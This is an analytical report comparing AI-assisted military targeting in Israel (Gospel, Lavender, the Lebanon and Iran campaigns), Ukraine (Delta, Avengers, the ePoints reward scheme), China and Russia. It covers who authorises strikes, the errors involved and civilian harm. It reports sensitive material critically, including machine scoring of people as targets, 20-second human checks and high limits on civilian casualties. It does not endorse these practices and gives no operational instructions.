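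*Gospel*, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects as targets. The IDF describes it as a tool that combines separate datasets and directs analysts to objects with a possible military link. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, says in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that other programs first gather and classify the intelligence, and Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* cites the military's stated goal of a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's. Such a match is a strong check if analysts reach their own conclusion first, but in the IDF's description they start from Gospel's suggestion.

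*Lavender* deals with people, and the accounts of it conflict. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces a second investigation by +972, based on testimony from six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A separate program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home.

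The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold chosen by the staff. He credited it with finding commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He stressed that people made the decisions, and the system may not have been Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's later denial.

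### The disputed figures from Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The six officers said the military then began to allow the bombing of any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, which it had previously allowed only for senior commanders.

| Subject | What the officers said | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | Up to 37,000 at the peak | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
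| Review | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect, to check that the target was male | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| Errors | About 10 per cent, from a sample of several hundred | The tools reduce errors and are never the sole basis for a target |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | Up to 15 or up to 20 | Officers assess each strike individually |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a senior commander | More than 100 on several occasions | Forces do not strike when expected harm is excessive |

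The 20-second check covered only the target's identity. Staff still had to estimate civilian harm afterwards, although one officer, "B.", said they hardly considered it in the first week. B. did dozens of these identity checks a day. Sixty would have taken 20 minutes, so a lack of time does not fully explain why the checks were so brief. Another officer said they were brief because the army did not want to spend staff time on junior militants.

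The sample cannot show how many of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, although a 10 per cent error rate would imply about 3,700. The people who checked it looked at whether suspects were affiliated with Hamas, but not whether they still carried the phones that the system was tracking. B. said most mistakes arose because a militant had given a phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. He also said officers lowered the cut-off score on days when they ran short of targets, which would tend to let in weaker matches. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have recorded some civilians as correctly identified.

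The officers' accounts of the limits on civilian deaths do not agree either. B. recalled a limit that fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again, while "A." remembered the high limit lasting for most of his service. "E." thought the mass bombing of junior militants had ended after a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's results only about two weeks into the war. The officers may have seen different parts of the operation, but their accounts do not establish one constant policy.

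Outside analysts have not had access to the systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify claims about them, but concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### How much came from the software

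Some of the reported failures came from the software and its data, including poor matches between people and phones and an automated count of the people in each house that +972 found to be inaccurate. Commanders decided how broadly to define a Hamas operative, where to set the cut-off score, whether to strike people at home and how many civilian deaths to accept. Three officers said commanders also chose unguided bombs for junior militants to save more expensive weapons. The military replied that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.

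Israel's reading of the law also enlarged the pool of targets. Merriam explains in *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023) that Israel, like the US, considers every member of an organised armed group open to attack, even one without a continuous combat role. He regards Israel's legal positions as mainstream and its military lawyers as exceptionally competent, but he had no inside knowledge of how Israel was conducting the new war. He notes that Israel accepts the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, including for homes and schools. That presumption would have little effect if membership were defined broadly and checked only cursorily.

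The bombing of "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings, is the clearest evidence that policy influenced targeting. The military counted 1,329 of them among the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population, but the air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target. Israel had bombed such buildings in 2014, five years before it set up the targets directorate, so the idea did not come from AI. The military's earlier practice was to empty the buildings before bombing them, but residents said it struck some without warning in 2023.

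Israel's reported limits on civilian deaths were also unusual by American standards. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. The limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

But the thresholds would have had less effect without the software. Staff could compile files on a few dozen senior commanders by hand, but not on tens of thousands of junior members. In earlier wars, the bombing slowed when the military ran out of prepared targets, whether or not commanders wanted to continue. A senior officer said in 2023 that the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them, so this shortage no longer limited the bombing. An expert in a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, attributed the higher death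 toll to the combination of faster systems, doubts about their accuracy and a looser threshold for civilian casualties.

The military said its tools had "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if the average strike does less collateral damage, total harm can rise when forces carry out three times as many strikes a day.

A large target bank also needs constant checking. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. The IDF revalidated its files periodically, but not often enough.

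### Lebanon and Iran in 2026

Israel's targeting in Lebanon depends heavily on tracking individuals. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report by Bulos, describes a system that combines data from phones, cameras, Wi-Fi signals, drones, government databases and social media. The system then searches this data for links to known militants and departures from a person's routine.

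Bulos reconstructs the killing of Ahmad Turmus, 62, who acted as a liaison between Hezbollah and residents of his village. In February an Israeli officer telephoned him and asked if he wanted to die alone or with those around him. Turmus left his family, drove away and died in a missile strike seconds later. Relatives called him a former fighter with an administrative role, while Israel said he was helping to rebuild Hezbollah's military infrastructure. The call spared his relatives, in contrast to the reported practice in Gaza. Bulos could not establish what put Turmus on the list, so AI's role in selecting him is inferred from how such systems work.

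Israel's target bank in Lebanon went out of date. Hezbollah replaced its dead commanders with people Israel hardly knew, and Israel had too little time between wars to rebuild its files, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Iran Data’ Guides Israel to Hezbollah Leaders in Lebanon*. Assassinations declined early in the 2026 war, and the newspaper's sources said data from outside Lebanon was decisive in finding the targets Israel did hit. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* documents damage that ranged from one destroyed room to flattened residential buildings.

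The teams had months to prepare for the war with Iran. After the 12-day war of June 2025 they expected another round, and a military source told ynet that the number of targets had since grown by hundreds of per cent. The teams had to replace many target files because Iran had moved headquarters, missiles and senior officials. The new target bank also covered the government and its internal security forces, to prevent the regime from restoring control. Once Israel had air superiority over Tehran, surveillance aircraft found dozens more targets.

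The bank also helped bring the US into the war. Before the war, Shlomi Binder, the head of Israeli military intelligence, showed American intelligence agencies an "unprecedented scope of targets", which ynet's source said increased their trust. The Economist reported that American planners were astonished when the Israelis arrived with thousands of Iranian targets and the munitions needed for each. On 28 February the American and Israeli air forces are thought to have flown more than the roughly 1,300 attack sorties that the US flew on the first day of either Gulf war.

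Each country kept its own software, and both had people approve each target except in extreme cases such as air defence. But a European general familiar with the American system thought Israel gave its software more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed to give it. The reported coordination concerns intelligence and planning, and neither ynet nor The Economist describes a joint procedure for approving strikes.

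### New organisations and foreign suppliers

Unit 8200 now develops AI in a centre called "The Studio", where soldiers work alongside reservists from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. All Israel News reports that they also use language models to sort Arabic social media. The military has also changed its training, and The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF's cutting-edge 'targeting cell' course* (2026) describes an officers' course shaped by lessons from Gaza. To deal with distant enemies, the General Staff has raised its Depth Corps to a strategic command, according to JNS.

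Foreign companies supply some of the technology. The OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), an AI-generated summary of press investigations, names Microsoft and OpenAI as suppliers of AI for tracking targets. It attributes wrongful targeting to faulty translations and misidentification, including of high school students. In September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the military was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The restriction concerned mass surveillance, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry.

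## Ukraine: a shared battlefield map with decisions close to the front

Ukraine's forces share targets through Delta, a digital map that soldiers and generals open on phones, tablets and laptops. A drone crew that spots a Russian gun can mark it on the map, and a nearby battery or another drone crew can attack it before it moves. Units near the front build much of the picture and appear to decide most strikes, so Ukraine is close to distributed command. But the defence ministry runs the map, and several reforms since 2023 have moved control towards Kyiv.

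### A map that started with volunteers

In 2016 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began building a map of enemy positions for soldiers fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The developers added tools to the system, now called Delta, as units needed them. When drone crews found that they were jamming one another and flying overlapping missions, for example, the developers wrote a program for scheduling flights. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study from late 2024, contrasts this approach with the Pentagon's, which started from a central plan to connect everything. CSIS concludes that Delta closely resembles what the Pentagon has struggled to build.

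Bondar (2025) explains in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* that Ukraine had few resources and no strategy ready for such a system, so it had to adapt while fighting. A simple map was useful to a platoon immediately, whereas a grand design would have been useful only once its parts were connected. Delta's developers also made changes quickly, issuing more than 30 software releases in 2022 alone.

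The military argument for deciding close to the front is that it saves time. A howitzer may leave its position minutes after firing, and infantry can disappear into a cellar before a distant headquarters answers a request. The crew members watching the target also have the most recent view, so they can tell whether the gun is still there and whether anyone else has arrived.

CSIS got some of its information from Delta's developers and the ministry, who have an interest in making the system look good. In 2024 the developers were still working on software to manage the whole sequence from reconnaissance to confirmed destruction, so Delta was better at sharing targets than at managing strikes.

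### How Delta, Kropyva and Avengers fit together

Delta, the shared map, takes in reports from reconnaissance units, video from drones and fixed cameras, satellite data and tips that civilians send through chatbots. Eight centres along the front combine this intelligence. According to CSIS, military personnel add information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Each object on the map has a classification, an image and details of its source, so an officer who doubts an entry can contact the person who reported it.

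Each level of command has its own access rights, so different levels see different versions of the map. The owner of a video stream decides who may watch it.

*Kropyva*, Ukrainian for "nettle", helps artillery crews plan and calculate their fire. A scout enters a target's coordinates on an Android tablet, and the app automatically sends them to the nearest battery. The volunteer group Army SOS developed the app in 2014. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. Kropyva and Delta exchange data, but in late 2024 they were not fully integrated.

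*Avengers* is the part that clearly uses AI. The defence ministry's innovation centre developed it to find military equipment in video. It works inside Vezha, a program that streams drone footage to crews, artillery and command posts. A territorial defence battalion originally wrote Vezha for its own use. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether some of Ukraine's other targeting tools use AI or ordinary automation. Much of the speed that commentators credit to AI may therefore come from conventional software that sends coordinates to the right tablet.

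The best-known figure for Avengers, 12,000 detections a week, comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, which NV's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024) dates to 23 September 2024. It counts pieces of enemy equipment that the software found in video, not strikes or correct identifications. That is about 52,000 a month, less than a tenth of the number of objects that CSIS says personnel reported. The two counts may overlap or use different definitions, but people still seem to have supplied most of the information.

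In a newer statement, from August 2026, the ministry described a detection system that developers trained on the Avengers Labs platform. Janes reports that the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of targets in real time. If that means 70 per cent of all targets visible in the video, the system misses three in ten. The figure does not measure how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. CSIS reports that Avengers can tell decoys from real equipment, but gives no test results.

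The ministry presents Avengers as an aid to operators, who make the decisions. Because Avengers runs inside Vezha, an operator can compare each detection with the footage. This check is useful if the operator has time to look properly, although automation bias can affect an operator who sees the software's answer first.

### One howitzer, from video to strike

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a Russian self-propelled howitzer under some trees. The video reaches a command post through Vezha, and Avengers marks the vehicle. *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the detection time at 2.2 seconds. An operator confirms that the object is a howitzer and adds it to Delta. Units can set alerts for particular areas or kinds of object, so a battery waiting for enemy artillery in that area gets a notification.

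If the battery takes the target, its crew receives the coordinates through Kropyva, which also works out how to aim the gun. The closest published figure for how long this step takes is for Griselda, an AI-based system that gunners use alongside Kropyva. Griselda gathers intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said in 2023 that information took 28 seconds to get from Griselda to the recipient.

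A drone crew could attack the howitzer instead. Drone operators plan about 106,000 missions a month in Mission Control, Delta's scheduling program, where they enter the time, location and purpose of each flight. Another program identifies friendly drones so that Ukrainian troops do not shoot them down. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a newer app that lets one operator assign targets directly to crews from a tablet in real time, without using the radio.

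The figures of 2.2 and 28 seconds describe different systems and leave out the operator's check, the commander's decision and the attack itself, so their sum does not show how quickly Ukraine can strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to reach a gun ten kilometres away. Faster software helps most when the delay comes from finding the target or passing it on.

After the strike, a second drone films the result. The crew can upload the video to Delta, where it serves as evidence for the points scheme.

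### The formal chain and the authority units use

Formally, Ukraine's military has a conventional hierarchy. The commander-in-chief, Lieutenant General Mykhailo Drapatyi, heads the armed forces, and the General Staff plans and coordinates their operations. Groupings of forces and corps hold sectors of the front, and brigades fight within them. The corps are a recent addition. *Ukraine's Third Army Corps Says It Halted Russian Advances* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that a year has passed since the Third Army Corps became the first newly formed corps to take charge of its own sector, where it holds a 150-kilometre line.

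The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch that operates drones, work in the same sectors as the corps but do not answer to the corps commanders. Two units that see the same howitzer on Delta may therefore report to different superiors.

Judging by their tools, brigades and smaller units appear to have considerable freedom to strike. Kropyva sends a target from the scout to the nearest battery without passing it through the General Staff, and drone operators schedule their own missions. The number of targets also suggests that no single headquarters approves every strike. In August 2025 the then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, Janes reported. One headquarters working around the clock would have about 43 seconds to approve each target.

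That total is also several times the daily average of US strikes in the Iran war, but the two are hardly comparable because a target in Ukraine may be a single vehicle, while one in Iran may be a whole missile site.

Still, someone who can send coordinates to a battery may not have the authority to order it to fire. CSIS and Nadibaidze and colleagues explain how data moves but do not identify which officer in a brigade approves a strike, or which kinds of target that officer must refer to a higher command. That Ukraine delegates widely is therefore an inference from its tools and its pace. The inference is fairly strong for a target such as a howitzer near the front, but much weaker for one in a town.

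Ukraine looks much more like a hierarchical force when it strikes deep inside Russia. A temporary joint centre has handled these strikes, and Ukraine is now replacing it with a permanent Long-Range Effects Command that will both plan and carry them out, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026).

### Points instead of orders

Ukraine's government also influences what front-line units attack by rewarding them with equipment. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a unit earns points for confirmed hits and exchanges them for drones and other equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market.

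To claim points, a unit enters the hit in Delta. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report. Staff at Brave1, the government agency that devised the scheme, verify the claim, dev.ua reports. The unit then chooses equipment and orders it from the manufacturer, and the state handles payment and delivery.

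The scheme steers units because the government can change what each target is worth. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a tank at eight points and a drone pilot at 25. A commander with one drone ready and both targets in range remains free to attack the tank, but the drone pilot will earn the unit three times as much equipment. The full list of values is classified. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, gives several of the changes:

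| Date | Change in the rewards | Effect the government wanted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Double points for hitting Russian soldiers | More attacks on small infantry assault groups |
| March 2026 | Extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems | Faster spread of effective tactics |
| April 2026 | Drone operators worth twice as much as infantry | More attacks on Russian drone crews |
| December 2026 | Jet-powered attack drones worth five times as much as propeller-driven ones | More interceptions of the faster drones |

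In this unusual arrangement, Kyiv sets the priorities, while the unit chooses the target, the method and the equipment it buys afterwards. The government also learns which products work in combat. It combines this information with data from Delta to decide what to buy centrally, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

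The scheme is large enough to affect behaviour. About 95 per cent of drone units use it, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*. By November 2026, units had ordered more than $2 billion worth of equipment, according to Mukhina's article on the Brave1 Market. In-stock items arrived in about eight days.

It is harder to show how far the points changed what units attacked. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that units used drones to eliminate more than 18,000 enemy combatants in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. The reward for hitting soldiers also doubled that September. But Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward at the time, so crews had more soldiers to attack regardless of the reward.

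Points also favour results that a camera can record. A crew that keeps a road closed for a week may have fewer recorded results than one that hits several soldiers beside the road. The ministry has partly dealt with this by awarding points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. Successful units may also get more drones and then score more easily, while units in quiet sectors fall behind. Normal military supply continues alongside the scheme, which limits that effect.

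### Records, errors and the law

Delta keeps a lot of data that investigators can use. It never deletes data, and it records the source of each reported object. By contrast, the American NGC2 prototype had no activity log in September 2025. Mission Control automatically records how drones perform, and the points scheme gives units a reason to save video of their strikes. But that video does not show who approved the attack, what that person knew or how much civilian harm they expected.

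Brave1's check also differs from legal review in its purpose, which is to confirm hits so that staff can award points. This can leave open whether a strike was lawful, as in a case the Washington Post described. In April 2026, a Russian soldier threw his hands above his head and began to run as a Ukrainian attack drone approached. A second drone filmed his body. The Post described him as panicking. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not try to escape, so a pilot in this position has to interpret a gesture within seconds. Brave1 sees the videos only after the strike.

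The points do give units one reason for restraint. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one.

There is little evidence about errors. A woman who had helped to show Delta to foreign officers told CEPA, a research institute in Washington, that such tools had "dramatically reduced friendly fire". Her claim is plausible, since Delta shows friendly positions and identifies friendly drones, but it is a supporter's impression rather than a count. The detection figures for Avengers leave out false alarms, so they do not show how often the system is wrong.

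CSIS does not discuss legal review in its study of Delta. In 2024 Nadibaidze and colleagues found little detailed public information about how either side in the war used AI to support strike decisions, and could not tell how often Ukraine used Delta or with what results. Two years later, Tollast and colleagues still found little detailed public data on whether the checks in recent digital targeting were sufficient. They add that confirming a radar detection by eye may matter less in the open country of eastern Ukraine than in populated areas. A procedure that works against guns in tree lines may therefore be inadequate in a city.

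### Local decisions on a state-run system

In 2023 the defence ministry took over Delta from the volunteers who had started it, and in August 2024 Ukraine officially adopted it across its armed forces, border guard and police. A year later Shmyhal signed a decree to introduce it at every level of the armed forces, and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange". The ministry can now decide who gets access, which programs connect and what happens to the data. It can also offer the software abroad, and in November 2026 Germany agreed to work towards using Delta without access to Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026).

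Central ownership gives the services one system where they might otherwise have had several, and CSIS found that development sped up after the ministry took over, despite slower hiring and more regulation. It also reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes how Ukraine uses Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Palantir's chief executive claimed in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees Delta partly as an attempt to keep command software under Ukrainian control.

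Ukraine's targeting near the front can therefore fairly be called "distributed", since units share what they see and usually seem to act on it themselves. The system they use is not distributed, because soldiers depend on one ministry's map and on the satellite internet links that connect them to it. If a force lost access to Delta, its local commanders would still be in place, but each would know much less about what the others had found.

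### Attrition and the wider plan

Critics of local targeting worry that a campaign may fail despite many successful strikes. Tollast and colleagues raise this concern about European armies and cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can divert reconnaissance from more valuable targets, such as supply hubs. The points scheme could make this worse because it rewards a unit for hitting the soldier in front of it even when a depot 60 kilometres away matters more to the campaign.

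These strikes do, however, serve a plan of attrition. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because Russia could not send enough reinforcements to replace them. Doubling the points for soldiers served that aim. In April, Ukrainian officials counted more than 35,200 Russian troops killed or incapacitated by drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said that for five months in a row Russia had lost more soldiers than it could mobilise.

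Attrition may not be enough. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, told the Post that Russia would not run out of manpower and that its forces were not shrinking significantly. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. He thought Ukraine also needed to coordinate its drone brigades with the corps and expand its strikes behind the front, and that it was working on both.

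The new Long-Range Effects Command addresses part of the criticism because its permanent staff can plan a series of attacks on refineries or missile factories in a way that a front-line battalion cannot. Drapatyi may also form more units for medium- and long-range strikes. He has been more cautious about the front. In December 2026 he told Militarnyi that he supported unified command over all the forces in an area, but he decided against placing the Unmanned Systems Forces under the corps. Units had disagreed about who was carrying out tasks in which area, but Drapatyi said they had since settled these disputes without an abrupt change to the chain of command.

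## China and Russia: authority held at the top

Chinese and Russian doctrine reserves the important targeting decisions for senior headquarters, whereas Ukraine's front-line brigades seem to choose most of their own targets. Both states want AI to help those headquarters decide faster. There is less evidence about China, which last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam. Outsiders can therefore study its organisation, doctrine and purchases, but not how it conducts strikes. Russia has fought on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022, and its front-line units have departed somewhat from its doctrine.

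### China's line of command

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. The Central Military Commission, a small body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands it. Since a 2016 reform, the commission has sent operational orders to five theatre commands, each responsible for a region. The Eastern Theatre Command, for example, covers Taiwan. The army, navy and air force train and equip the units that the theatre commands use, much as the American military departments do.

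In each large Chinese military unit, the commander shares authority with a political commissar, a party officer of equal standing. The commander leads on operations, while the commissar leads on personnel, discipline and loyalty. Both answer to the unit's party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. In an emergency, the officers in charge may act first and report to the committee afterwards. A committee can spend days considering a planned strike on an air base, but a missile launcher may drive away in twenty minutes, so dynamic targeting probably depends on the emergency rule. China has published nothing like NATO's matrix of target engagement authority, so outsiders don't know which commander may approve which strike or whether the commissar has to agree.

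The Chinese Communist Party treats its own control as an aim in itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists party control first among three "core interests" on which China will not compromise. In July 2024 the party announced reforms that gave discipline inspectors more power to investigate corruption. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the widespread removal of generals and admirals, including some removals that had not been public before. A leadership that trusts its senior officers so little has a political reason to make strike decisions itself, whatever the military arguments.

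The commission has also tightened its control over the military's networks. In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare units for eight years, and divided its work among three new organisations. One of them, the Information Support Force, builds and runs the networks that carry data between the services and the theatre commands. It answers directly to the commission, which therefore controls the networks that carry its orders. It is not publicly known how well the new force has connected the services' separate systems.

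### Why Chinese doctrine favours a central picture

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a planned progression from mechanisation (modern machinery) through informatisation (networks and data) to "intelligentisation" (using AI and related technologies to decide faster and strike more precisely). The PLA is working on the last two at once.

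Two concepts connect this programme to targeting. *System destruction warfare* aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. *Multi-domain precision warfare*, which the Pentagon considers the PLA's core operational concept, uses AI to help find weak points across the enemy's system and strike them.

These ideas justify central authority better than the party's wish for control does. Suppose a coastal missile battery detects an American destroyer. A headquarters with satellite images and intercepted signals may know that a supply vessel 300 kilometres away is a better target because six ships depend on it. The battery can't work this out because it can't see those ships. Long-range missiles are also scarce, and an attack on an American ship could widen a war between two nuclear powers, so political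 leaders have good reason to make that decision themselves.

The argument depends on the data reaching headquarters and on somebody there making sense of it in time. China's own command posts and networks would be obvious targets for an enemy with the same theory of war.

### Tighter control, or better junior officers?

PLA leaders have complained for years about the "five incapables": officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this helps explain the PLA's interest in decision-support systems. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises the work of researchers who go further, arguing that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command, fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it, and hope AI will compensate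 for a lack of combat experience.

One prediction is that AI will tighten central control. If software merges data from every sensor into one picture and drafts the orders, senior commanders can direct units they once had to leave to subordinates. Some PLA purchases fit this prediction. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted software that would automatically combine intelligence from several sources according to the target's location. A headquarters with both would need fewer commanders between itself and the aircraft.

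The opposite prediction is that AI will make up for weak initiative at lower ranks. Software could show an inexperienced officer several workable plans and flag dangers that a veteran would notice. Senior commanders might then delegate more, which would bring the PLA closer to mission command. The PLA has asked for tools to support tactical decisions too, so there is also some evidence for this prediction.

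The procurement documents can't settle the matter, because they describe what the software should do, not who may act on its advice. Both predictions could also come true. A captain who usually accepts the software's first suggestion would have the formal authority to act without waiting for orders, but headquarters would have made much of the decision in advance by supplying the software's rules and data. To find out how the PLA really works, an observer would need to know how often junior officers overrule the software and what happens to them when they do.

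### From tender to fielded system

The best public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from tenders, in which PLA units invite companies to bid for work. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They translated the tenders with a language model, read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals of those on command and targeting.

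Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. PLA units wanted to follow ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, recognise submarines from sonar, see through camouflage and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. A few requests were for assessing damage after a strike. The emphasis on the sea fits China's main concern, a war over Taiwan, in which the PLA would have to track American ships and submarines. Some apparent targeting projects may have been ordinary surveillance, since the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects.

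Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably prototypes. The researchers could not tell which ones had worked or entered service. They also had no access to classified tenders, which may cover the most important systems.

Contracts are better evidence than tenders, because a supplier has agreed to deliver something. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco and colleagues work, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about one in 200. There were many more tenders, but the two studies counted different things, so their totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

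| Kind of evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | More than 9,000 AI-related requests in 2023 and 2024 | PLA units wanted the product |
| Contract | 343 AI-related equipment contracts in 2020 | A supplier agreed to deliver it |
| Experiment or training | Officers use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour | Soldiers use a tool outside combat |
| Fielded targeting system | None confirmed by the tender study | Units depend on it in operations |

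More recent requests involve language models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a tender for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The tender is only a request, but it shows that PLA units want to use commercial models for command as well as office work.

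A Pentagon report quoted by Deseret News (2026) found that limited access to high-performance AI chips still held back China's AI sector in 2024, although China was looking for workarounds. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

In 2024 Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the tender study, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the writers doubted that the PLA could collect and manage enough good military data, and some questioned whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they could not follow. Chinese scholars also often doubt that the PLA could keep its networks secure in wartime.

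The shortage of combat data is a particular problem for the Chinese military, which hopes AI will substitute for combat experience. Ukraine and Russia can train software on video of real attacks, but a Chinese model trained on exercises would reflect the planners' assumptions about war, including the mistaken ones.

### Russia's two complexes

Russian doctrine assigns authority largely by distance. In the 1980s Soviet theorists, including Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, expected precise long-range weapons to make large formations too vulnerable. Armies would have to disperse, and sensors would have to pass targets to weapons almost immediately. The theorists described two systems for this. A *reconnaissance-fire complex* links sensors to artillery for the battle near the front, while a *reconnaissance-strike complex* links them to longer-range weapons for attacks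 deeper behind enemy lines.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*, a RUSI paper, set out the zones in which these systems operate:

| Zone | Distance behind the enemy's front line | Level in charge | Typical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Up to 40 km | Brigades and divisions | Artillery and loitering munitions |
| Operational | Up to 200 km | Corps and armies | Rocket launchers and aircraft |
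| Operational-strategic | Up to 500 km or more | A grouping of forces | Iskander and similar missiles |

A strategic zone beyond these is for long-range cruise and ballistic missiles. The logic is much the same as in NATO's matrix. An artillery shell usually affects a local fight, but a ballistic missile is scarce and may hit something that matters to the whole campaign.

The General Staff is at the top of this structure. It plans operations for all the services and, unlike the American Joint Chiefs, can also command them. Its chief, General Valery Gerasimov, has commanded Russia's forces in Ukraine since January 2023.

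Soviet artillery officers used tables that showed how many guns and shells they needed to destroy each kind of target. Russian military writers now want AI to make similar calculations for whole operations. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the planned software would forecast losses and the speed and depth of an advance, then map alternative courses of action for the commander, who would still make the decision.

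Russia is a long way from that goal. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, Russian assessments put the military's image and signal analysis at six to nine, but its text analysis at only one to three. The weakness in text analysis matters because commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning and execution time drafting, presenting and getting approval for documents.

### What the war did to the doctrine

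In eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, small Russian battalion groups often struck targets within minutes of finding them. In 2022 Russia tried to do the same along a far longer front and mostly failed. Some strikes still came quickly, but Ukrainian soldiers remembered others arriving almost three hours after detection.

Long-range strikes were slower still. Staff sent target data to the strategic command in Moscow, which passed it to the military districts to include in a 24-hour strike plan. This worked for fixed targets such as bridges and fuel depots, but an air-defence battery could move before the plan took effect. Central control also did not reliably reserve scarce weapons for important targets. In one reported case, Russian forces fired three ballistic missiles at a single reconnaissance platoon, perhaps because they had few other precise weapons at the time.

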